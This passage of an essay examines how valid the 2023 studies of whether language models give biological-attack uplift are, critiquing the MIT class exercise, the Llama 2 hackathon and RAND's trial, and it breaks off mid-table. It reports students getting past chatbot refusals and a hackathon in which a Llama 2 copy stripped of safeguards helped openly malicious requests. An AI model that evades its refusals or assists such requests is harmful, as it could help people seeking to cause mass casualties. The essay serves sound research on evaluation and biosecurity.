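# Construct validity of the 2023 biological uplift and misuse evaluations

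## What the tests claimed to measure and what validity requires

A biological uplift evaluation tests whether access to an AI model makes a person more able to carry out a biological attack. The models are large language models, programs such as ChatGPT that learn from large amounts of text and answer questions in ordinary prose. Their training text includes scientific papers and discussion forums, so a model can explain specialist material to someone who would struggle to find it or follow it alone. Sandbrink (2023) warned early, in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, that language models could make existing knowledge accessible to more people and so lower the barriers to misuse.

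Nobody can test that claim by counting attacks, which are very rare and which no researcher could stage. Researchers instead questioned the models, or gave people a model and graded what they wrote. Some of this work was red teaming, which means testing a system by having people act as adversaries or probe it for harmful output. Some took the form of a trial, in which one group had a model and another did not. Six efforts make up most of the public record:

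- March 2023: OpenAI released its GPT-4 model with a system card, a document on the model's risks, which drew on red teaming by outside experts.
- June 2023: Soice, Rocha and colleagues (2023), in *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?*, reported a class exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in which non-scientist students questioned chatbots for an hour.
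- July 2023: Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, described red teaming of its own systems with biosecurity experts.
- October 2023: Gopal and colleagues, some of whom had also worked on the MIT exercise, reported a hackathon in which participants questioned a model with its safeguards and a copy without them.
- January 2024: Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, compared attack plans that small teams wrote with and without a model. They did the work for RAND, a think tank.
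- 31 January 2024: OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) gave the results of a trial with 100 people, half of whom could use GPT-4.

The two reports published in January 2024 belong with the 2023 evaluations because both concern 2023 models. Mouton and colleagues tested models as they stood in the summer of 2023. OpenAI's standard model was equivalent to gpt-4-0613, a version from June 2023.

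### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a test score as a measure of a construct, which cannot be observed directly. A committee of the American Psychological Association coined the term between 1950 and 1954, while working out what researchers should investigate before publishing a test. Two of its members, Cronbach and Meehl, then developed the idea in a 1955 paper. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* defines a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". Anxiety and the ability to plan experiments are examples. In the 2023 evaluations, the construct is the ability to carry out a biological attack.

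Cronbach and Meehl use spelling tests as an example. A teacher who wants to know which pupils can spell could read words aloud and have the class write them down. Dictation takes a long time to mark, so the teacher gives a multiple-choice test instead, where pupils pick the correct spelling from a list. The multiple-choice test is a proxy, something easier to measure that stands in for the construct. It may be a poor proxy, because some pupils recognise a correct spelling but could never produce it, and others guess well. The teacher can check by giving the same class both tests and seeing whether the pupils who do well on one do well on the other.

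This check works because the teacher already has a measure that everyone accepts, which psychologists call a criterion. Cronbach and Meehl meant construct validation for cases where investigators do not accept any single criterion or set of tasks as defining the quality they want to measure. Attack capability is such a case, because there is no equivalent of the dictation to compare scores with. Evaluators have to rely on indirect evidence instead. For instance, experienced virologists ought to outscore students, and scores ought to agree with other measures of the same ability but not much with measures of something else, such as writing skill. Even this evidence can be hard to interpret. Cronbach and Meehl point out that when two tests of the same construct disagree, the disagreement alone does not show whether the fault lies in one test, in the other, or in the idea of the construct.

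Messick (1995) argues in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* that validity belongs to the meaning of scores and not to the test itself, so the same scores can be good evidence for one interpretation and bad evidence for another. OpenAI's scores might be a sound measure of how well people gather information but a weak measure of whether they could mount an attack. Messick applies the same standard to actions, so anyone who restricts or releases a model based on a score needs evidence that the score supports that decision.

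Messick also names the two main ways an interpretation of a score can fail. A test can be too narrow and leave out important parts of the construct (construct underrepresentation), as the multiple-choice test leaves out producing a word from memory. Scores can also vary for reasons unrelated to the construct (construct-irrelevant variance), as when pupils guess. AI makes this second problem worse, because a model can make an answer longer and more fluent without making its user more capable.

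A test can still have value when no criterion exists. Messick accepts that researchers must sometimes do without a particular kind of evidence, but asks them for a compelling argument from the evidence they have. Anyone making that argument for the 2023 evaluations has to answer four questions.

Messick wants a test's tasks to be representative as well as relevant, because a test made up entirely of relevant tasks can still leave out much of the skill. Experts usually judge coverage by examining the tasks, but outsiders often cannot do this for biological evaluations. OpenAI, for example, withheld its task list and scoring guide as an information hazard, meaning that spreading true information could cause harm. That is a good reason, but readers must take the coverage largely on trust.

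A high score on a written answer should go with real success at the task the answer describes. In the spelling case, the teacher checks this against dictation. For biology, the nearest available check is harmless work in a wet lab, where people handle cells, chemicals and other physical materials.

If people with a model do better than people without one, a valid test has to show that the model is the reason, rather than the luck of who ended up in which group. Random assignment deals with much of this problem, provided that the groups are large enough and the comparison group gets no help from AI. The second condition has become harder to meet. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, warns that search engines now build AI into their results, so people with "only the internet" may get AI help anyway. OpenAI anticipated this and told participants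 in its internet-only group that using such features would disqualify them.

Results from graduate researchers may not hold for terrorists, and results from one model provide little evidence about its successor. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends treating a single study as evidence about one particular combination of people, task and system.

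Methodologists label these questions differently. Messick folds most of them into construct validity. Another tradition, associated with the psychologist Donald Campbell, keeps that term for the match between a study's operations and the ideas behind them. It uses "internal validity" for whether the study establishes cause and "external validity" for whether its results carry over to other settings. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 16 people with experience of running uplift studies, follows that tradition but also counts a badly chosen comparison group as a threat to construct validity. That seems right for uplift, because a comparison is part of what the word means. *Principles and Guidelines* adds a separate heading for statistics, since an otherwise sound study can have too few participants to detect an effect.

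### Uplift

Uplift is the change in a person's chance of success when an AI model joins the resources they already have. As a formula:

uplift = P(success with model and internet) − P(success with internet alone)

Uplift is the success rate with the model and the internet minus the success rate with the internet alone. People tend to forget the second rate. Suppose 45 of 50 people complete a research task with a model and the internet, and 45 of another 50 complete it with the internet alone. The 90 percent success rate with the model sounds alarming, but the uplift is zero. The model may have answered every question correctly and still added nothing, because people could already find the answers by searching.

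A low score can also accompany substantial uplift. Suppose that on a harder task, 6 people out of 50 succeed with the model and 1 out of 50 succeeds without it. The score with the model is only 12 percent, but the uplift is 10 percentage points. A test in which everyone has the model cannot measure that difference. For this reason, OpenAI made improvement over existing resources one of the design principles of its trial. This principle is based on marginal risk, the risk a technology adds beyond that posed by existing tools and sources.

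The same result can look large or small depending on whether it is reported as a difference or a ratio. Going from 1 success in 50 to 6 in 50 is a gain of 10 percentage points, but also a sixfold increase. Later studies have often used the ratio. A table in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), for example, lists ratios of 2.53 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 in one trial and 4.16 for the accuracy of novices in another. Readers need both measures because even a small gain can produce a large ratio when the baseline is close to zero.

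The 2023 trials also departed from the formula in practice, because neither could observe success at an attack. Mouton and colleagues had experts rate plans on a 9-point scale, OpenAI had experts mark answers out of 10, and both compared average scores between groups. An average score can rise without the chance of success rising. If a procedure works only when every step is right, a group whose average rises from 4 to 5 out of 10 may be no more likely to make it work.

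*Principles and Guidelines* collects conflicting definitions of "uplift". RAND researchers count any gain in human performance from access to AI, while the UK's AI Safety Institute ties uplift studies to bad actors and harmful tasks. According to the paper, OpenAI rarely uses the term, and then for changes from one model version to the next. But in its January 2024 trial, OpenAI used "uplift" for the difference between people with GPT-4 and people without it.

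Some researchers doubt that a single number is the right goal. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which grew out of trying a protocol on volunteers, argues for prioritizing description over statistical power. Power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists, and it is low in small laboratory studies. On this view, researchers learn more by recording how an AI system changes what people do at the bench than by testing whether uplift occurred. This view has some merit, especially while studies are small, but a regulator deciding whether a model makes attacks substantially easier still needs some estimate of how much easier, which even rich description does not provide.

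### From model output to harm

Several steps separate a chatbot's answer from harm to a population. The model produces an output, and a user understands it and gets usable information from it. The user then turns that information into a workable plan, carries out the plan in a laboratory, and causes harm with the result. An evaluation observes one or two of these steps, so any conclusion about attacks requires inferring the rest.

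| Link in the chain | Who observed it in the 2023 evaluations |
|---|---|
| Model output | OpenAI's system card, Soice and colleagues, Anthropic, Gopal and colleagues |
| Information a user understands | OpenAI's trial, through written answers to research tasks |
| Workable plan | Mouton and colleagues, through expert ratings of written plans |
| Laboratory execution | Nobody |
| Harm | Nobody |

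If anything, the table overstates what the studies measured. Mouton and colleagues recorded what experts thought of a plan, but not whether it would work. OpenAI deliberately built its five tasks around unrelated processes so that a participant's answers would never form a plan. This was a sensible precaution, but it means the trial cannot show whether a person could join the stages together.

The missing links matter because, when each step depends on the one before, the probability of completing them all is the product of the probabilities for each step. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 20 percent of would-be attackers can write a workable plan using the internet, and that 1 percent of those with a plan can execute it. The chance of doing both is 0.2 percent. If a model doubles the share who can plan to 40 percent but doesn't help with laboratory work, a test of planning would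 show an uplift of 20 percentage points, while the chance of completing both steps would rise only from 0.2 to 0.4 percent.

A test of planning can also understate uplift. Suppose a model does not help people plan but coaches them through laboratory problems, so that 5 percent can execute a plan where 1 percent could before. The planning test would show no uplift, even though the chance of completing both steps had risen fivefold, from 0.2 to 1 percent. A test of an early link can therefore mislead in either direction, and we can tell which only from evidence about the later links.

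Both errors were possible in interpreting the 2023 studies. Soice and colleagues used an hour of chatbot answers to suggest that models will make the most dangerous agents widely accessible, even to people with little or no laboratory training, once someone credibly identifies such agents. They drew a conclusion about the whole chain of steps from evidence about the first. Walsh (2024), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, challenged RAND's reassuring conclusion that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state actor. RAND had tested the ability to produce a plan, so the conclusion may overstate the result. Walsh raised the same doubt about OpenAI's finding of "at most a mild uplift" in biological threat creation, since its participants had only looked for pieces of information. OpenAI had itself warned that information alone is not enough to create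 a biological threat and that its trial did not test physical work.

The laboratory link can be observed. When Los Alamos National Laboratory announced work with OpenAI on evaluating biological risks, it noted that the earlier experiments had dealt with written tasks. Researchers have since watched people do harmless laboratory work with and without a model, at first in groups of ten or fewer and then in a much larger trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). No such evidence was public in 2023, so anyone who used the written tests to judge the risk of an attack had to make assumptions about the laboratory work.

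### What policy rested on the tests

US policy began to rely on this kind of testing while the methods were still new. On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from seven companies. Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* lists them as Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection. The first commitment in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) is to red-team new models, with attention to how they could lower barriers to developing, acquiring or using weapons. The companies also promised to publish reports on their safety evaluations. The White House acknowledged that such evaluation was "an open area of scientific inquiry".

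The commitments covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, and the White House gave GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of the existing frontier. GPT-4, which OpenAI tested in its trial, therefore fell outside them. The GPT-4 result could inform decisions about covered models only if it also held for a stronger system, and a single trial could not establish that.

*Executive Order 14110*, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, called for "robust, reliable, repeatable, and standardized evaluations of AI systems". It created the category "dual-use foundation model" for large, general models that perform well at tasks posing a serious security risk, for example by "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to design, synthesize, acquire or use biological and other weapons. Companies developing such models had to report the results of any red teaming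 for that risk to the government, even before there was federal guidance on how to test for it.

The definition sets a demanding standard for a test. It concerns non-experts, whereas half of OpenAI's participants had doctorates in biology and RAND's teams consisted of researchers. It concerns making and using weapons, which are among the last steps in the chain. It also gives no number or comparison to define "substantially". A written test could inform a judgement on these points, but someone still had to argue from the test results to that judgement.

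Mouton and colleagues presented their work as a contribution to the kind of threat assessment the order called for. On 2 February 2024, two days after OpenAI published its trial, Esvelt, Gopal and Jeyapragasan (2024) wrote on behalf of the biosecurity organisation SecureBio to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the agency responsible for guidance on testing under the order. They cited the RAND and OpenAI studies as evidence that current models did not seem to increase biological risk significantly, but added that the models were advancing rapidly. Esvelt had also worked on the MIT class exercise, which reached a much more alarming conclusion. The two positions are compatible, since the earlier one was a forecast and the later one a judgement about existing models, but an official who read only the first would have formed a very different view of the danger from one who read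 only the second. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to CounselStack's copy of the US Code. In June 2026 he signed another that seeks only voluntary review of new models before release, as NHPR reported in *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

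## Tests without an internet-only group: the MIT class exercise and hackathon

Measuring uplift requires an internet-only group, whose members do the same task without a language model. Two of the 2023 tests, run by overlapping teams at MIT, lacked one. Policy papers soon cited the earlier test as evidence of danger, and the dispute that followed shows why the missing group matters.

### The class exercise

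Soice and colleagues ran their exercise in a course called Safeguarding the Future. They split non-scientist students into three groups of three or four and gave them an hour to see whether chatbots could help an untrained person cause a pandemic. People with graduate-level training in the sciences did not take part. Each group shared one computer to question the chatbots, which included GPT-4 (with a limit of 25 questions), GPT-3.5, Bing, Bard and some open models, which anyone can download. Afterward, each group reported what it had learned and how much effort the answers had taken. The paper is based on these reports.

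The methods section of "Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?" calls the work a "qualitative classroom exercise" and acknowledges that it lacked the repeated prompts and detailed records of a rigorous experiment. The only replication came from having three groups work independently, and all the students had already heard experts discuss biological risk. The paper describes no scoring guide, so there was no preset threshold for how much a group had to find before the result counted as alarming.

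The reports also depended on what the students could recognise. Non-scientists will struggle to tell a correct technical answer from a fluent wrong one. The authors could tell, and they noted that one of the chatbots' suggestions missed an important requirement.

Students could also use search engines on their own devices, so a group's useful fact might have come from a chatbot, from a search that a chatbot's answer suggested, or from an unrelated search. Nobody can now tell which. Letting the students search was still the right choice, since a real attacker would have the internet too. But the exercise lacked groups that had only search engines, and it lacked enough groups of each kind to keep one unusually able student from deciding the result.

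The exercise does give decent support to the claim that the chatbots' safety training was unreliable, though Soice and colleagues claimed more than that. They reported that the chatbots answered most questions freely. Two groups met occasional refusals and got past them, and the third met none. A single failure is enough to show that a safeguard can fail, so this claim doesn't require an internet-only group.

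They claimed much more, as the previous section described, but accepted that chatbots could not yet lead non-experts through the whole process, and certainly not in an hour. They attributed this mainly to gaps in public knowledge about suitable agents, and much less to the limits of the models. That may be right, but it is a specialist judgement about biology that an hour of student chatbot use could neither confirm nor refute.

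The exercise also lends little support to the paper's recommendations, which were that outside experts evaluate every new model larger than GPT-3 before public release and that developers remove the most dangerous publications from training data. By the paper's preliminary estimate, those publications make up less than 1 percent of the papers in PubMed, the main index of biomedical research. Someone could reasonably favour both measures, but the case for them rests on how bad a pandemic would be and on what experts think models will soon do.

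### The hackathon

Four months later, in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?*, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) examined the narrower question of what publishing a model's weights would mean for safeguards. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Once a developer publishes them, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model privately or alter it, and the developer cannot take it back.

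Participants had two copies of the largest version of Meta's Llama 2 side by side. It was then the largest language model with public weights. One copy had Meta's safeguards. Other developers had removed the safeguards from the second copy, and the team then trained it further on virology papers.

The 17 participants were recruited from the Boston area through professional networks. Some knew no biology and others were graduate students in synthetic biology, but none specialised in virology. They had one to three hours to work out how someone could obtain a dangerous virus, and they had to pose as attackers who were open about their intentions.

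Gopal and colleagues gave this instruction because they wanted to learn about future models with reliable safeguards. Existing models usually refused blatantly dangerous questions but often answered dangerous questions that looked harmless. If participants asked only blatant questions, the safeguarded copy of Llama 2 could stand in for a future model that refuses everything dangerous.

Only 11 of the 17 participants closely followed the instruction to make openly malicious requests. In their sessions, the safeguarded model nearly always refused and the altered one nearly always tried to help. The other six sessions are harder to interpret because the hackathon was meant to simulate perfect safeguards, and responses to less openly malicious requests show how present safeguards behave.

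To score the sessions, the team worked out several feasible routes from public sources, listed the key information each step required, and marked the chat logs against this list. They kept the list private as an information hazard, so outsiders cannot check whether it contains the right items or how strictly the team marked the logs.

None of the participants obtained enough information to complete any route, although one came very close. The authors then changed what the study measured by asking the altered model themselves about each item participants had missed, and found that it could supply every answer. They reported that in their own tests the model could take a user along the easiest route in 30 minutes, as long as the user could recognise and ignore its mistakes.

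That condition is demanding. Participants lost a lot of time to invented citations and false facts, and a person who can spot these errors already has much of the expertise that the model is supposed to provide. The authors also knew what to ask, because they had written the list. The authors' queries tested whether the model could produce the information, which is the model output link in the chain from the previous section. The participants' logs tested the next link, whether a user gets the information. The authors could find every item but no participant could find them all, which suggests that much of the difficulty lay in knowing what to ask and what to believe.

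### What the hackathon compared

The hackathon compared two models, which makes it look more controlled than the class exercise. The difference between the models shows how much the safeguards withhold, but not how either one compares with a search engine.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the private list had 20 items, and that people found 12 of them with the altered model and 3 with the safeguarded model. If people with only a search engine also found 12, the altered model would have added nothing to what was already possible, and the 9-item gap would show only that the safeguarded model was unhelpful. If they found 2, the same gap would be very worrying. The hackathon had no internet-only group, so its results cannot show which case applies.

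| Comparison | What it measures | Made in the hackathon? |
|---|---|---|
| Altered model against safeguarded model | Effect of removing safeguards | Yes |
| Altered model and internet against internet alone | Uplift from an open model without safeguards | No |
| Safeguarded model and internet against internet alone | Uplift from a model as its developer released it | No |

Even the comparison of safeguards was confounded. All participants entered their questions into both models. They could use either answer to write the next question, and they searched the web for papers along the way. The altered copy had also been trained further on virology papers, so a better answer from it might have come from missing safeguards or from added knowledge.

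Still, the main result about safeguards is convincing. By the paper's estimate, an individual would have to spend 3 to 6 million dollars on rented computing power to train a model of this size, while altering it to remove the safeguards cost about 200 dollars. All but one participant found the altered copy much more helpful than the original. These results are evidence against releasing the weights of a dangerous model and relying on its built-in refusals.

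The private list is a further problem for inferring uplift from the scores. The team built it from online resources and scientific publications, so a patient searcher could in principle have found every item without a model. The list therefore couldn't reveal information that only a language model could provide. The scores also measured only whether people found the items, not how much easier the model made finding them.

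Gopal and colleagues anticipated the objection that people could have found everything elsewhere. They replied that they were not claiming otherwise, but that models save people from searching many pages and explain difficult material simply, which helps them judge quickly whether an idea is feasible. "Ease and apparent feasibility impact behavior," they wrote. This is a sensible account of how a model could cause harm without revealing any secret. But the claim that models make things easier is also a comparison. To test it, researchers would give the same task to people with and without a model and record how long they took and how many gave up. The reply is therefore another reason to include an internet-only group.

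A study with one group can still limit how large the uplift might be. Since the success rate with the internet alone cannot fall below zero,

uplift ≤ P(success with model and internet)

In the hackathon, 0 of 17 people succeeded. If each had an independent chance p of success, the chance that all 17 would fail is (1 − p) to the power of 17, which drops to 5 percent when p is about 16 percent. By that conventional standard, the result is compatible with an uplift of up to about 16 percentage points for people like these with a few hours and this model. This limit is loose and does not cover partial progress. Still, a one-group study can provide reassuring evidence when people fail, even though their success would not be evidence of uplift.

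### The critique by 1a3orn

In November 2023 the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn published the essay *Propaganda or Science* (2023) on the online forum LessWrong. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) had argued in a policy paper, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, that some future models would be too risky to release openly. 1a3orn checked every citation about biological risk in the paper and concluded that together they gave "an illusion of evidence".

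The essay begins with two principles for anyone who wants to restrict open models because of biological weapons. Under the Substitution Principle, they should have evidence that the models provide information people cannot easily get from other sources, such as textbooks or the internet. Under the Blocker Principle, they should also have evidence that lack of this information is a significant obstacle to making a weapon. 1a3orn compares this with nuclear weapons, where the main obstacle is probably access to refined uranium, so governments can control uranium without restricting physics textbooks.

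The Substitution Principle depends heavily on the meaning of "easily". If the principle covered only information that exists nowhere else, hardly any model trained on public text could fail the test, however helpful it was. 1a3orn takes the less extreme position that a model adds no danger if another source could replace it "with only a little inconvenience". One commenter replied that small inconveniences can matter a great deal, because many people give up when a task becomes slightly tedious. Both positions are plausible. An internet-only group could be used to measure how much small inconveniences matter, but neither MIT study had measured this.

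1a3orn tried a version of the missing test. After a handful of Google searches, 1a3orn judged that most of the alarming material in the class exercise was very easy to find, even for a non-expert. This check has the same weakness as the studies 1a3orn criticises. Unlike the students, 1a3orn had just read the paper and knew what to look for. The searches show that the information was online, but a student starting from nothing might have taken much longer to find it.

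The Blocker Principle is sound as a requirement, but 1a3orn's illustration of it is misleading. 1a3orn argues that if other obstacles make up 99.9 percent of the difficulty, a model can remove only the remaining 0.1 percent. This treats difficulty as work that can be divided into shares. But the chances of completing each step multiply, as the previous section explained, so a step that takes little work can still stop most people, and a model that got them past it could matter a great deal. It would make no difference only if nobody could complete the later steps. Neither MIT study addressed the separate empirical question of whether knowledge or laboratory skill is the main obstacle.

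The critique did the most damage to the policy literature by tracing its citations. Seger and colleagues gave two references for their claim that models "may therefore reduce the human expertise required" for dangerous research, but the only test behind either reference was an hour of chatbot use by students. The first reference was the class exercise itself. The second was Sandbrink's overview of AI and biological misuse, which cites the class exercise, reports no experiment of its own, and leaves open how much better models are than search engines at teaching dangerous material.

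1a3orn also found the exercise cited in an overview of catastrophic risks by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation. The overview cited it to support the statement that models like ChatGPT can give step-by-step instructions for creating dangerous agents. Soice and colleagues had not shown this. They wrote that the students did not have time to ask a chatbot to walk them through a protocol, and that the chatbots had instead pointed them to published protocols.

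Besides the class exercise, Seger and colleagues relied on OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 and on Anthropic's red teaming, in which biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours with the company's models. Anthropic concluded that a model without safeguards could speed up misuse compared with having only the internet. That is the right comparison, but Anthropic published no data to support its conclusion. 1a3orn accepted the conclusion as "more than zero evidence" but objected to laws based on it. The class exercise was therefore the only public experiment among the policy paper's sources on language models and weapons.

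Seger and colleagues were also careless with the company evidence. They correctly reported that Anthropic considered the effects "likely small today" and expected serious risks within two to three years. But elsewhere they wrote that red teaming of Claude 2, Anthropic's model at the time, had found "significant potential for biosecurity risks", which a reader would take as a finding about Claude 2 itself.

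1a3orn's broader conclusions need more caution. The essay treats one policy paper as representative of the field because AI policy experts had praised it, but a commenter pointed out that the four experts were co-authors. 1a3orn also noted that a single funder, Open Philanthropy, had supported many of the organisations involved, and suggested that it might have been paying for research to support a ban it already wanted. A commenter from another funded organisation replied that the funder almost never told grantees what to study. Open Philanthropy had also funded the institute that employed a researcher who argued that knowledge was not the main obstacle. The funding pattern does not establish the funder's motive, and the missing comparison group would be a flaw whoever had paid for the work.

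Critics objected that the hackathon team had trained its model on public virology papers and then blamed the model for the resulting knowledge. In a revised version of the paper dated 1 November, the team stated that this training had not appreciably improved the model. 1a3orn objected that the team gave no experiment to support this. The objection is fair, because the revised paper contains no results that compare the altered model before and after the extra training. If the team is right, the training did not distort its comparison of safeguards, but readers cannot check this from the paper.

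### Replies to the critique

A co-author of the hackathon paper, speaking personally, replied in the comments under *Propaganda or Science*. The co-author agreed that a group using only Google would have made the study substantially more rigorous, and that without one the paper did not show that current open models significantly increase the risk of bioterrorism by non-experts. The team had discussed including such a group beforehand but decided against it, and the co-author did not explain why in the comment.

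The team was considering adding a search-only group afterwards. The co-author expected any resulting bias to be in a safe direction, presumably because people in that group who had heard about the published study would find the task easier, making the model look less useful by comparison.

The co-author maintained the paper's main claim, which concerned future models, and argued that critics wrongly treat models as machines for repeating information, when their real value is as cheap experts. On this view, newcomers to a laboratory mostly need answers to practical questions they would otherwise ask a senior graduate student, and models can increasingly answer these. The co-author challenged anyone who doubted this to bet that language models would have almost no effect on pharmaceutical or general biological research over the next 3 to 10 years, and asked anyone unwilling to take that bet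 to explain why weapons research would be different.

This is a good argument, since a tutor that helps every other kind of biologist would probably help malicious ones too, but it does not depend on the hackathon. 1a3orn had already objected that the experiment was irrelevant if the conclusion was about future models, and the co-author called this "not an unreasonable criticism". The co-author accepted that the team could have argued the same case without running the event, but thought policymakers would have found it less clear. If so, the hackathon was mainly a demonstration. A demonstration can draw attention to a real problem, but its scores are not a sound measure of how big the problem is.

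Later trials that compared people with and without newer models found large gains on written biology tasks, so the forecast now has better support than it did in 2023. The 2023 results are still not valid measures of uplift, because the hackathon would have produced much the same scores whether the forecast was right or wrong.

1a3orn also answered the argument about tutors by pointing out that most of the questions a beginner would ask a tutor are ordinary biology questions, which closed models, available only through the developer's own service, can answer too. If danger comes from good general teaching, restricting open models alone will not remove it. The hackathon team would say that a developer can monitor a closed model and correct its faults, whereas nobody can recall published weights. They are right, but that is an argument about control after release, and the hackathon did not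 measure the value of that control either.

Other commenters correctly objected that 1a3orn had misdescribed the policy paper at the start of the essay as favouring a ban on powerful open models. Seger and colleagues recommended risk assessments, staged release and government oversight where the stakes are high, and they stated in a footnote that they did not claim existing models were already too risky. 1a3orn conceded that the essay should have paid more attention to the difference between current and future models.

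But 1a3orn had a reasonable reply. In the same footnote, Seger and colleagues said they made no predictions about the risks of the next generation of models, but earlier in the paper they had called it "prudent to assume" that these models could be capable enough to make specific extreme risks real. A planning assumption is not quite a prediction, since people can sensibly prepare for events they don't expect. But a government asked to act on the assumption needs some reason to think it likely, and for biology the paper's reasons were the class exercise and the unpublished company data.

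An employee of SecureBio, where several of the MIT authors worked, argued that researchers in this field often have evidence they consider too dangerous to publish, so their public papers may look weaker than their actual reasons. The employee admitted that secrecy also prevents outsiders from correcting someone who has misread a secret example. 1a3orn answered that people who want laws passed on secret grounds should meet a higher standard in what they do publish, and should pay informed opponents to work with them. Secrecy does not explain the missing internet-only comparison in these two studies, because a team can keep its task and scoring list private and still report how many items an internet-only group found.

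### The marginal risk framework

During this argument, researchers from Stanford, Princeton and elsewhere were trying to set a general standard for such claims. In *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (December 2023), Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues wrote that the critical question was the marginal risk of open models relative to either closed models or existing technology, and that evidence on it was "quite limited".

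Two months later, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) turned this into a six-step framework in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. The framework is based on threat modelling in computer security, where analysts set out who might attack a system, how, and what already protects it. Kapoor and colleagues applied it to seven published studies of different kinds of misuse, including the hackathon paper. The table gives the six steps as they would apply to biosecurity and the hackathon paper's score on each.

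| Step | What a biosecurity study would need to show | Score for Gopal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Threat identification | Who the attackers are, what resources they have and how they would use a model | Clear |
| Existing risk | How far such people could get without open models | Absent |
| Existing defences | What already stops them, and how well it works | Partial |
| Evidence of marginal risk | How much an open model adds to the internet or to a closed model | Absent |
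| Ease of defence | Whether new or improved defences could deal with the added risk | Absent |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | What the conclusion takes for granted, including about future models | Absent |

Some of these scores are debatable. Gopal and colleagues proposed, as a defence, making developers who release weights legally liable for catastrophes and requiring them to carry insurance. Kapoor and colleagues gave no credit for this because the paper offered no evidence that it would work. The score on marginal risk leaves little to dispute, because Gopal and colleagues made no comparison with information on the internet.

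The framework also brings out a problem that 1a3orn's principles miss, which is that a study can find a large difference when it compares an open model with the internet and none when it compares it with a closed model, or the reverse. The hackathon team wanted to know what open release adds, so closed models were a natural baseline, but the team represented them with a model that refused nearly everything. Kapoor and colleagues objected that the paper did not examine how people could misuse closed models despite their safeguards. Students in the class exercise had already gotten answers from closed chatbots with little trouble, so such misuse was a real possibility. The extra risk from open release was therefore probably smaller, relative to the closed models of 2023, than the contrast in the hackathon suggests. It could still be as large as the hackathon team feared if the comparison were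 with a future closed model that had excellent safeguards.

Only one of the seven studies, on child sexual abuse material, addressed all six steps. Kapoor and colleagues said that an incomplete analysis is not necessarily flawed, but that such a study does not show an increased risk by itself. A summary of the framework on the website of Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI) called the MIT study "a cautionary tale" of what happens when researchers leave out the comparison with closed models or web search.

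No single trial could supply all the evidence the framework requires. An experiment with volunteers can contribute to the fourth step, evidence of marginal risk, but it cannot establish how many people would attempt an attack or how well existing controls would stop them. Those steps need other kinds of evidence, some of which governments keep secret. The six steps work best as a checklist for a whole body of research, with researchers stating clearly which steps each study covers.

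Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that their framework is not enough to decide whether a developer should release a model. It covers only known risks and does not include a way to weigh them against benefits. It also gives no answer about what to do while the evidence is missing. People who worry about open models can argue that release is irreversible, so waiting for proof of harm may mean waiting too long, and supporters can reply that almost any useful technology would fail if its makers first had to disprove every suspected danger. The framework helps here mainly by keeping either side from counting missing evidence in its favour.

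By the time the framework appeared, trials by RAND and OpenAI had included one thing the MIT studies lacked, an internet-only group. Kapoor and colleagues cited both trials in a footnote as finding that language models did not significantly increase access to the information needed for an attack.

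## Few teams and large differences between them: RAND's trial

RAND's trial included an internet-only group, gave people weeks to work, compared with a few hours at most in the MIT studies, and had experts judge whole plans instead of separate facts. But the trial was small, and the 12 scores behind its main result varied so much from team to team that it could have missed a substantial benefit from the models.

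### Design and scoring

Mouton and colleagues wrote four scenarios, each with a fictional attacker's aims, target population and resources. Three teams of three researchers worked on each scenario. One team had only the internet, one had the internet and a language model identified as LLM A, and one had the internet and LLM B. Mouton and colleagues randomly assigned these 12 main teams to scenarios and tools. They withheld the models' names so that individual results would not mislead readers about any one product. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* later described the trial as a test of GPT-4, but RAND's account does not confirm this.

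Each team had seven weeks to write an attack plan, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on it. RAND suggested that every team include a strategist, someone with experience in biology and someone used to language models, so even an internet-only team would normally have its own biologist. The trial therefore tested whether a model helps a team that already has a biologist, rather than whether it can replace one.

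Eight judges, four experts in biology and four in security, scored the plans for feasibility. On their 9-point scale, 1 to 3 meant untenable, 4 to 6 problematic and 7 to 9 satisfactory. Each judge scored the plans alone, and then they all met for two days. For each plan, the judge with the lowest score explained it, the judge with the highest score replied, the others added what the first two had missed, and everyone then gave a final score.

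Mouton and colleagues combined the two kinds of feasibility into a viability score using the geometric mean, which is the square root of the two scores multiplied together:

viability = √(biology × operations)

The internet-only team in the third scenario scored 4.25 for biology and 3.00 for operations. Its combined score was the square root of their product, 3.57, which is close to the ordinary average of 3.63. The two methods differ more when the scores are far apart. A plan with scores of 5 and 1 gets 2.2 instead of 3, which seems reasonable because an attack needs both the biology and the operations to work. The scoring method did not produce the trial's result, since the gap between teams with and without a model is the same with ordinary averages.

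### The results and their uncertainty

The table gives the viability scores of the 12 main teams.

| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and model A | Internet and model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
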